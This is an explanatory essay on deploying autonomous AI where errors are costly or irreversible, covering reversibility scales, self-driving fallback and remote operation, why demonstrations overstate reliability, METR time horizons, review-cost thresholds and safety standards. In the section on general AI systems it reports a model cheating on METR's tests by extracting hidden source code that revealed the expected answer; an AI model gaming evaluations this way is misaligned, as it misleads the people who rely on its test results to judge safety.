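# Deploying AI where errors are costly and hard to reverse

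## What makes a deployment safety-critical

Autonomous AI systems drive taxis, issue refunds and edit company databases without a person approving each action. Most of their errors do little harm, and somebody corrects them. A use is safety-critical when one error can kill or injure a person or cause a similarly grave loss. The term applies to the use rather than the software, since the same language model may draft office emails and fill in prescriptions. A misplaced decimal point that is a nuisance in an email can cause an overdose in a prescription.

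Whether a deployment is safety-critical depends on how large a loss a single error can cause and whether anyone can undo it in time. Four examples show how widely errors vary.

| Error | Loss from one such error | Can anyone undo it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped word in a draft | Almost none | Yes, completely |
| A refund to the wrong customer | The sum refunded, plus staff time | Partly: the firm can ask for the money back or write it off |
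| A company database deleted with no backup | Large, sometimes the whole business | No |
| A car striking a pedestrian | Injury or death | No |

### Severity and reversibility

The severity of an error is hard to quantify. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tries to do so for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as file editors and payment services. A language model reads the record of what an agent did, identifies each error and scores its severity from 0 to 10. The researchers then group the scores as low, medium or high. This method works for comparing agents after they have run. Deciding whether to deploy one requires an estimate of the worst loss that a single error could plausibly cause, and the record of past runs may not contain an error that serious.

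The same scheme lists irreversible changes to data as one type of error, alongside timeouts and failed tasks. There is good reason to rate reversibility separately from harm. An email sent to the wrong colleague can't be recalled but is usually harmless. A bank can unfreeze a wrongly frozen account in a minute, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) insist on this separation in *Can You Undo It?* because an action that can be compensated for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

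Their scale for agents has five classes. R0 covers actions that change nothing. After an R1 action, the earlier state can be restored exactly, and after an R2 action, it can be restored with some bounded difference that the owner accepts. Destructive operations inside a closed system are R3 by default. R4 covers anything delivered to outsiders and any action the classifier does not recognise. The mistyped word is an R1 error if the editor keeps old versions. The wrong refund is R2 at best, and the deleted database is at least R3. The scale was built for software tools and does not cover the struck pedestrian, though that case clearly belongs with the irreversible errors.

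According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever is responsible can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The deleted database can't be restored because there is no record to restore it from. The refund can't be reversed, even though the firm's books show exactly what happened, because the money is in a stranger's account.

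Even for software, people find it hard to judge in advance what they could undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. He settled on a rating for 148, keeping the draft rating for 75, moving 67 towards "harder to undo" and moving six the other way. These figures do not measure how often the draft was wrong, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Still, his changes leaned strongly towards "harder to undo", which supports the pair's rule of treating an unfamiliar action as irreversible until someone has shown otherwise.

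The words "in time" matter a good deal, because an undo that works perfectly at first can do damage a few hours later. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit test files and then tried three ways of reversing the edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text, but if a second person had worked on the file since the edit, it also erased that person's work. A merge that compared the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. Physical cases have harder deadlines, such as when a car on a level crossing must be towed away before a train arrives.

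*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible when nothing can compensate for it or when the compensation costs too much to be practical. An error is therefore irreversible when nobody can undo its harm soon enough to matter, even if a remedy exists in theory.

### Late discovery and shared failure

A deployment is also harder to run safely when its errors take longer to notice. A collision is normally obvious at once, but a wrong entry in a medical record may surface years later, after several doctors have relied on it. In the meantime, an autonomous system keeps working and can make more errors. If a faulty rule sends out 400 wrong refunds a day, a daily check catches it after 400 and a weekly check after 2,800. Where errors surface late, a clean record in the first months is weak evidence of safety, since there may be errors nobody has found yet.

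The other property is whether all copies of the system can fail together. A fleet of cars running the same software can make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes one at a time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many units, or a system and its backup.

An average failure rate can hide the risk of many systems failing at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day, and a tow truck deals with it. If a single fault in the shared software causes every stall, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars stop together about once every three years. An operator who staffs for the average won't have enough tow trucks when that happens.

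Backups have the same problem. Suppose a main computer and its backup each fail on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one trip in 100 million. But if one in every hundred failures of the main computer also disables the backup, perhaps because they share a power supply, both fail on about one trip in a million. That is a hundred times as often, even though each computer is as reliable as before. Multiplying two small failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, so anyone who does it has to show that they are.

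### Automated driving systems, their limits and their fallback

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits. This definition follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under the regulation, the driving task includes what a driver does within milliseconds, such as steering and braking, and what takes seconds, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, but not choosing a destination. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, uses nearly the same definition.

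A system's operating limits are the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may work. Engineers call them the "operational design domain". A robotaxi company might confine its cars to one city, keep them off motorways and call them in when it snows. Any claim about the safety of such a car applies only within those limits.

An automated car will eventually lose a sensor or meet conditions it cannot handle. The system's response is called its fallback, and it is usually to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the vehicle is normally stopped and out of traffic. The term slightly overstates the safety of this state, because another driver can still run into a stopped car. In January 2020 the British standards body (BSI) defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020)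 used more accurate wording, in which the vehicle comes to a stable stop "in order to reduce the risk of a crash".

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed UN guidance in which an automated vehicle's minimal risk condition can range from stopping in a live traffic lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects to definitions this loose. If any state a system manages to reach counts as its minimal risk condition, a car that can only brake where it is will always meet the requirement, so the requirement has no effect.

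The commentary's remedy is to judge the stop by what the road and the parts of the vehicle outside the driving system would have allowed. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is acceptable. When a deer destroys the car's sensors, the car could still roll to the shoulder, but the driving system can no longer tell whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may well be right in that case, but it still counts as a failure of the system. This stricter reading is the useful one for someone judging another party's readiness, because poor design doesn't lower the standard a system has to meet.

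### Who has to act when the system cannot

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For safety-critical deployment, the important division is between driver assistance and driverless operation. With driver assistance (levels 1 and 2), a human must watch the road constantly and correct for whatever the system misses. A regulatory text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes the same distinction: assistance systems support a driver without replacing one, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage. In driverless operation (levels 4 and 5), the system handles its own fallback. Level 3 falls between the two because the system drives but relies on a person in the car to take over when it cannot continue.

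SAE International assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves, so a driver who stops supervising an assistance system is negligent but still the driver. This affects how to interpret a safety record, because miles under driver assistance reflect the system and a watching human together. The same is true of test miles with a safety driver, a person inside the vehicle who is ready to take over or stop it.

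Vehicles without a safety driver usually still involve people, who work remotely. In remote monitoring, a person watches continuously and is expected to notice trouble. In remote assistance, a person answers a request from the vehicle or proposes a path, while the system keeps driving. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes. Latency (the delay before an event reaches the person's screen, or before a command reaches the vehicle) then affects safety.

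Companies and researchers do not use these labels consistently. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that the same term is attached to different tasks and different terms to the same task. They also treat monitoring as a precondition of the other two roles. So it is safer to ask what the remote person can make the vehicle do. The EU rules take this approach. Under them, the "remote intervention operator" may, for example, confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, but may not drive.

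### Why driverless cars are the main case

Driving ranks worst on both of the opening questions, since one error can kill and nobody can reverse a death. Self-driving cars also have the longest and best-measured record of any autonomous system in a safety-critical use, partly because so many people drive. Human drivers' crashes provide a benchmark, which is the rate at which people have the same bad outcome in comparable conditions. The European Commission has written this comparison into law, defining a risk as "unreasonable" when it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

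Regulators have also made companies report incidents. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* is a notice about extending a US scheme that covers both automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance. New UN rules would go further, requiring manufacturers to have an audited safety management system covering the product's full life, and to monitor and report on how their vehicles perform after deployment (UN News, 2026). Those rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft regulation on 30 July 2026, and it stands unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

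A self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings can usually stop, and stopping is usually safer than continuing to drive. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a software agent that halts partway through a job can leave a database in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Lessons from driving that depend on being able to stop need changes before they apply to such systems.

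The work follows a fairly settled order. The team starts by viewing demonstrations sceptically, mainly because of the long tail (the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common). It then decides how rare a serious failure must be, gathers evidence that the system meets that rate, and writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It widens the operating limits in stages, designs the fallback, and chooses and staffs the remote human roles.

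## Why a good demonstration does not show readiness

Self-driving vehicles worked in demonstrations decades before anyone could pay for a ride in one. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. In about 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, took a test ride around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo didn't sell the public rides in cars with nobody at the wheel until years later. Karpathy told this story to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), and said self-driving was still nowhere near done.

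Karpathy's ride was good evidence that the car could complete that route on that day. A passenger on one trip can't find out how often the car would fail over millions of trips, and a safety-critical deployment depends on that failure rate.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines". Engineers often count reliability in nines. A demo that works 90% of the time has only one nine, while a system that works 99% of the time has two and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. After the first, he told Patel, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

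When each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, each one removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. A system with one nine is 90% reliable, so it fails on 1,000 trips out of 10,000. The second nine removes 900 of those failures, the third removes 90 and the fourth removes nine.

His figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Two or three nines in five years is one nine every 20 to 30 months. Patel puts the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles. On ten-mile trips, that is one bad trip in 40,000, which is about 3.6 nines beyond a demo that works 90% of the time. At Tesla's pace, matching the human standard would take six to nine years.

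This estimate is crude. Karpathy was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained, and he didn't say whether he was counting trips, miles or decisions. Patel's figure is loose too. He equates 400,000 miles with seven years of driving, which is about 57,000 miles a year, and few people drive that much. But the rule correctly predicts a gap of years between an impressive demo and a usable product.

Each additional nine of reliability takes so much work mainly because a team fixes the common failures first and is left with a long tail of rare ones. Suppose 1,000 situations each confuse the car once in a million miles. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 miles, but fixing any one of them lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%. Prospect also cites unusual situations as a reason self-driving cars took far longer than people expected.

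Engineers also have to find each of these situations before they can fix it. A car that fails every 1,000 miles gives them about 100 failures to study in 100,000 miles of driving, but one that fails every 10,000 miles has to drive a million miles to give them as many. So each additional nine takes ten times as much driving to supply the same number of examples. Karpathy's rule may be optimistic unless the fleet grows or simulation improves fast enough to keep up.

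### What a clean run can show

The farther a car drives in a demonstration, the more likely a flaw is to appear. A flaw that occurs once in a million miles has a 0.01% chance of appearing in a 100-mile demonstration. Cars in service drive much farther, so the flaw is far more likely to appear. The table compares that demonstration with a fleet assumed to drive four million miles a week.

| How often the car fails | Chance that a 100-mile demonstration shows a failure | Failures per week in the fleet |
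|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 miles | 9.5% | 4,000 |
| Once in 10,000 miles | 1% | 400 |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 0.1% | 40 |
| Once in a million miles | 0.01% | 4 |

The best car in the table fails a thousand times less often than the worst, yet an audience could hardly tell them apart, because even the worst car completes 100 miles without a failure about nine times in ten. A clean run rules out a car that fails every few miles, but it provides very little evidence about the differences in reliability that matter once a fleet is on the road.

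Long jobs create a second problem, because small error rates compound. If a system makes each decision correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n decisions without an error with probability pⁿ. A system that is right on 99.9% of decisions has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without an error. At 99.99% per decision, the chance is 90%, and raising it to 99% requires 99.999% accuracy per decision.

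A short demonstration will probably not reveal this. The system that is right 99.9% of the time would complete 95% of 50-decision demonstrations without an error, but it would make at least one error in nearly two out of three full-length jobs.

The formula is a simplification, since real errors are seldom independent and some are recoverable, as when a car drifts slightly and corrects itself before anyone is at risk. Errors tend to cluster in difficult situations, so a system with a given average error rate will complete more jobs without error than the formula predicts, but fail repeatedly in a few kinds of situation. An operator who knows which situations those are can keep the system away from them. Someone planning a demonstration can also avoid them, and the audience then won't see where the system fails.

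### How a demonstration flatters the system

The simplest way to get a demonstration without failures is to choose the route. If all of a self-driving car's failures happen on 5% of a city's streets, a route that avoids those streets will show none, however many rides the host gives. The host may not be dishonest, because engineers naturally show visitors the roads they have tested most. Karpathy trusts a demo least when someone has prepared it just to show him, and somewhat more when he can interact with the system himself. A sceptical buyer can go further by picking the route on the day and asking to ride in the worst weather and traffic that the operating limits allow.

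Choosing among attempts has the same effect. If a system succeeds half the time, a team that films five attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one good video. The video is genuine, but a viewer who doesn't know about the other four attempts will badly overestimate the success rate.

A self-driving car demonstration may also rely on human help that the audience doesn't see. A safety driver may touch the brake, an engineer may restart the software between runs, and a remote operator may respond when the car requests guidance. Karpathy suspects that remote operators step in more often than passengers realise. This help is acceptable if the finished service will have it too, but the demonstration misleads if the service won't, or if the company can't afford to provide it for every car.

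Even test data can contain hidden help. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests the tool had been drawing on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

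A test may also be too short or too narrow to include the conditions that cause trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to continue for more than a handful of turns. The paper treats this as a failure that seems obvious in hindsight, and the long tail consists largely of such failures. They are hard to catch because, as IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* explains, automation shifts human error from driving to coding, where a mistake can go unnoticed until a particular situation exposes it.

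Someone who has watched a good demonstration should ask how many attempts came before it, who chose the conditions, and who could have intervened. The most useful thing to request next is a complete log of attempts under the same conditions, with every intervention marked.

### The same gap in general AI systems

General AI systems show a similar gap between occasional and dependable success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this gap with "time horizons", which express the length of a task as the time a human expert would need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. At the 80% horizon, METR expects it to succeed four times in five.

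In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task it completes half the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Requiring 80% success, which is still far too low for anything safety-critical, cuts the task length by a factor of about ten.

Both figures come from one curve. METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits this formula:

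chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply a β of about 0.6. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 19 seconds.

That last number was not measured, and nobody should plan around it. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explained that the current tasks can't support a 99% figure. Measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Yet METR also says that when reliability is critical and the results are hard to check, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

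The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 may be smaller than tenfold. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people are noisy, and correcting for the noise gives horizons of roughly 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a sixfold gap. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also lowers the 50% figure, to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR (2026) released the current set of tasks, it had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

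METR found that part of the gap comes from models occasionally failing tasks that should be very easy, which flattens the whole curve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. An audience will forgive a slip on an easy task if the system then does something difficult, but such slips matter more to an operator, because easy tasks make up most of the work in many jobs and nobody expects the system to fail at them.

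METR also reports that, on tasks taking a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could use them to give a flawless demonstration every time.

A model can also score well by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. For a buyer, a passed test is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked how the system passed it.

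Time horizons are easy to misread, and METR lists several things they do not measure. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. It doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for that long, since models usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who knows the work would often be quicker. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen. METR's January note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

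A time horizon also doesn't measure harm. Tasks are scored pass or fail, so an agent that gives up without doing damage gets the same mark as one that deletes the database. Two models with the same 80% horizon could differ enormously in how dangerous the 20% of failed attempts are.

Real work may be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam analyzed data that Google and OpenAI had released on their staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives task lengths 41 and 33 times longer at the same success rate. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and staff may well hand over harder work as models improve. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason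 to test a system on the work it will do.

### Other explanations for the delay

Driverless cars may have taken so long for reasons other than unreliable software. Vehicles and sensors are expensive, and so is mapping each city in detail before a service opens. Regulators can withhold permission, courts and insurers must decide who pays for a crash, and the public may not want the cars on its streets. If these were the main obstacles, the early demonstrations would have been better evidence of readiness than the arithmetic suggests, because the technology would have been ready before these obstacles were resolved.

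In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had very few cars because they weren't economical, given the cost of running them and the capital needed to build the service. Cost could plausibly keep a working fleet small, but it doesn't explain well why companies kept safety drivers in their cars for years. Safety drivers have to be paid, so a company that trusted its software would have saved money by removing them.

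Self-driving cars are expensive partly because their software is unreliable. Companies pay for extra sensors, detailed maps and remote staff because the software would fail too often without them. Cheaper hardware would help only if the car were just as reliable with it.

Regulation has slowed some uses of AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, regulators often enforce the safety limits on high-stakes AI, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. They also accept that there are credible concerns about rules onerous enough to cause "runaway bureaucracy". Regulation explains delays in self-driving cars less well. The UN's rules for automated driving were still a draft in July 2026, when driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in American cities. A regulator who can't tell how often a car fails also has good reason to refuse a permit, so some regulatory delay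 comes from delay in producing evidence. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that without sufficient regulation, companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly.

Liability mostly turns a failure rate into a cost per mile. Suppose a serious crash costs the operator $10 million. One crash every 10 million miles adds a dollar to the cost of each mile, which would ruin most taxi businesses. One every 100 million miles adds ten cents. An insurer who doesn't know which rate applies will also charge for the uncertainty. Unsettled law can hold back a car that is safe enough, but better evidence about crashes would remove much of the difficulty.

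Public trust is harder to assess. Karpathy mentions people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars, and expects other kinds of AI to meet similar resistance. Hostility can slow the growth of a service, and one terrible crash could turn a city against it. But hostility mainly affects cars that are already on the road, so it can't explain much of the time it took before passengers could hail one.

Most plausibly, unreliability kept the human driver in the car, and cost has since been the main reason fleets have stayed small. Karpathy is one practitioner speaking from memory, and he doesn't try to divide the delay among its causes. But his account suggests a way to check a company's claim that cost or regulation is slowing its launch. If the company won't run even a few vehicles without a safety driver where the law permits it, it probably has doubts about its software too.

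### Whether better models will shorten the tail

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly in safety-critical work. They base this partly on their earlier study of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as who will commit a crime or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used the newest methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to anticipate everything a complex model may do in use.

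That evidence is suggestive at best. Regression is also inexpensive, easy to explain, and often about as accurate as newer methods on small tables of data. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say more empirical work would help explain the lag.

Their argument from driving is stronger because they identify a mechanism. Better software let self-driving cars handle more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. This took more than two decades, while AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. A program can lose a million games of chess without hurting anyone, but a car has to be safe enough for each new set of roads before it can collect data there, which limits how much faster each round can be than the last.

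*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but it counts slow adoption in safety-critical fields among their good points. The deeper disagreement is over whether AI progress requires real-world use. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with AI 2027, a forecast in which a research lab develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. If a lab could produce a system that already handled rare situations, the slow process of learning from real-world use would matter much less.

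Patel put a version of this objection to Karpathy. He said much of the decade spent on self-driving went on basic perception and on enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Because current models already have much of that ability, he suggested, deploying AI in a new field might be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of the needed ability models would have without further work. He agreed that newer models are more general, but thought they were still fallible and had many gaps to fill.

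Patel's objection has some merit. If a model can reason about situations it has never met, engineers no longer have to find and fix every rare failure individually. A single improvement might remove hundreds of them, and each additional nine of reliability might then take much less work than it did at Tesla.

METR's results give a rough idea of how fast this could happen. On its curve, the chance of failing a short task is close to (t/h)^β, where t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% horizon. With Claude Opus 4.6's β of 0.6, the horizon must grow about 48-fold, or between five and six doublings, to cut that chance tenfold. METR's January note gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months for the horizon, and reports roughly sixfold growth over the previous nine months. Each tenfold cut, which adds a nine to reliability, would then take about three years at the long-run pace,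 or about 20 months at the recent one.

So steady exponential growth in time horizons would produce a march of nines, at a pace close to the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollection implies. The match could easily be luck. A steeper curve, which some of METR's other methods give, would need only about four doublings for each nine. But models fail easy tasks more often than the curve predicts, so the later nines could take longer.

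Recent evidence is mixed on how quickly the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, known as the 80% horizon, is growing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert in the institute's survey had forecast for the end of the year. But Naam finds that the length of real task OpenAI's models could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. METR already calls its readings above 16 hours unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

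Faster progress would make systems ready sooner, but it wouldn't make a demonstration more informative. Suppose a new model cuts a car's failures from one in a million miles to one in 100 million. A 100-mile demonstration would be free of failures 99.99% of the time with the old model and 99.9999% of the time with the new one, so a passenger who rode with both would almost certainly be unable to tell which was safer.

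## Setting the failure rate the system must meet

Before a team sees its test results, it should decide how rare serious failures must be. Afterwards, it will be tempted to choose a rate the system already meets. The right rate depends mainly on how much damage one error can do and how well a person could catch errors before they do harm.

### When a system can act without review

Suppose an AI system prepares payments and a person checks each one before it goes out. Let p be the system's error rate, L the loss from one error, c the cost of one review, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Without review, the expected loss per payment is pL. With review it is c + (1 − d)pL, because the firm pays the reviewer and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. Acting alone is cheaper when

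pL < c + (1 − d)pL

which simplifies to

p < c/(dL)

Suppose a review costs $5, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and each error costs $50,000. Skipping review then saves money only if the system makes fewer than 1 error in 8,000 payments. If each error costs $5 million, the limit is 1 in 800,000.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form, since a mistake in one field may cost far more than in another. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) simplifies the condition by assuming a perfect reviewer, so d is 1 and the limit is c/L. That assumption tightens the limits above to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

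A worse reviewer makes the limit looser. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, the $50,000 limit moves from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 2,000. This is because review is worth less, even though the system is no safer. A team that finds it can drop review should therefore check whether the reason is a reliable system or reviewers who miss too many errors.

The rule also only compares automating with review to automating without it. At an error rate of 1 in 8,000, either option has an expected cost of $6.25 per payment. If the firm gains less than that from automating a payment, it shouldn't automate the payment at all.

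### What the rule leaves out

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* lists complications including differences in skill between reviewers, correlated errors, queues and errors that the review adds. Correlated errors matter because an invoice that misleads the system may also mislead the reviewer. Estimates of d should therefore use errors the system really makes, since a test with obvious planted mistakes will overstate d.

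When the stakes are high, errors introduced by review can greatly change how reliable a system must be before review stops being worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer also turns one in 10,000 correct payments into a wrong one, and each causes the same $5 million loss. Review is then worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above about 1 in 7,900, rather than 1 in 800,000. Raising the loss further barely changes this threshold, because the reviewer's mistakes become more expensive too.

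*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses a review rule that accounts for the reviewer's mistakes and gives false alarms and missed problems different costs. The chance of error that triggers review therefore depends on the system's answer. If a missed problem costs far more than a false alarm, an "all clear" needs review at a lower chance of error than a warning does. When reviewers can't handle every case that qualifies, the rule sends them the cases where review saves the most money on average.

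The most serious omission from L is the losses that fall on people outside the firm. For a safety-critical use, L has to include everyone's losses. If a firm expects to pay only $500,000 of a $5 million loss and counts only that share, it will calculate a limit of 1 in 80,000, which is ten times too loose, and the victims will bear the rest of the loss.

### Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

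The review rule assumes that p is known and that the decision is made today. Often a team is unsure of p and could learn more by waiting. Arrow and Fisher considered this problem for a wilderness that might be developed, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The owner can put off developing the land but can't restore it once it's developed. If the owner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value.

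Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

A two-period example shows how this works. A sound system earns 10 in each period it operates. An unsound one causes a single loss of 100 and earns nothing. If the team waits one period, it finds out which kind it has, and then deploys only a sound one. Let u be the chance that the system is unsound. The expected results are:

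- deploy now: 20(1 − u) − 100u = 20 − 120u
- wait one period: 10(1 − u) = 10 − 10u
- never deploy: 0

Waiting is better than deploying now when u is above 1/11 (about 9%), but deploying now is still better than never deploying as long as u is below 1/6 (about 17%). Between those two figures, a team that considers only "deploy" and "don't deploy" will deploy, even though waiting would be better.

| Chance that the system is unsound | Deploy now | Wait, learn, deploy only if sound | Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway |
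|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 1 in 5 | −4 | 8 | −12 |

If the team can repair most of the damage, so that an unsound system loses only 20, waiting is better only when u is above 1/3. A team that could recover from a failure can therefore reasonably launch with doubts that should stop a team whose failure would be permanent.

The last column of the table shows that delay alone has no benefit. Keeping the cars in a garage for a year reveals nothing about how they drive, so the waiting period has to include tests or a small pilot. The tests also have to be good. If they catch only half of unsound systems, waiting yields 10 − 60u, half the result of deploying now, and is not the best choice for any value of u in this example.

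People who invoke option value can also overstate the benefit of waiting. At a 1 in 10 chance of unsoundness, a team that waits and learns nothing should not deploy and ends with 0, while a team that waits and learns expects 9. The information is therefore worth 9 to a team that has already decided to wait. But deploying now would have been worth 8, so waiting gains only 1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the larger quantity, Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, from the smaller, the option value that Dixit and Pindyck defined for investments.

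### The standards in use

Cost alone gives a very loose safety standard for driving. Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour in a car that averages 15 miles an hour, or $2 a mile. If the driver would prevent 80% of fatal crashes, each valued at $10 million, the review rule would let the company remove the driver once the car has fewer than one fatal crash every four million miles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. The company could therefore follow the rule and still kill people at about 18 times the human rate. This is why regulators set standards that companies must meet regardless of how much they would save in wages.

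One option is to require the system to do better than the average human. A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justified only if they promise less harm than human driving. Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, accept this as a minimum but show that it is hard to apply. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so a car that keeps to the safest roads could look far safer than the average human driver without driving any better.

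The vehicles differ too. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than human-driven cars only because every car in it has automatic emergency braking. The same cars would be safer with a person driving, but the comparison with older cars hides this.

**A system can be required to perform as well as a careful and competent human.** This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least this level. In June 2026, the UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* proposed draft principles. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

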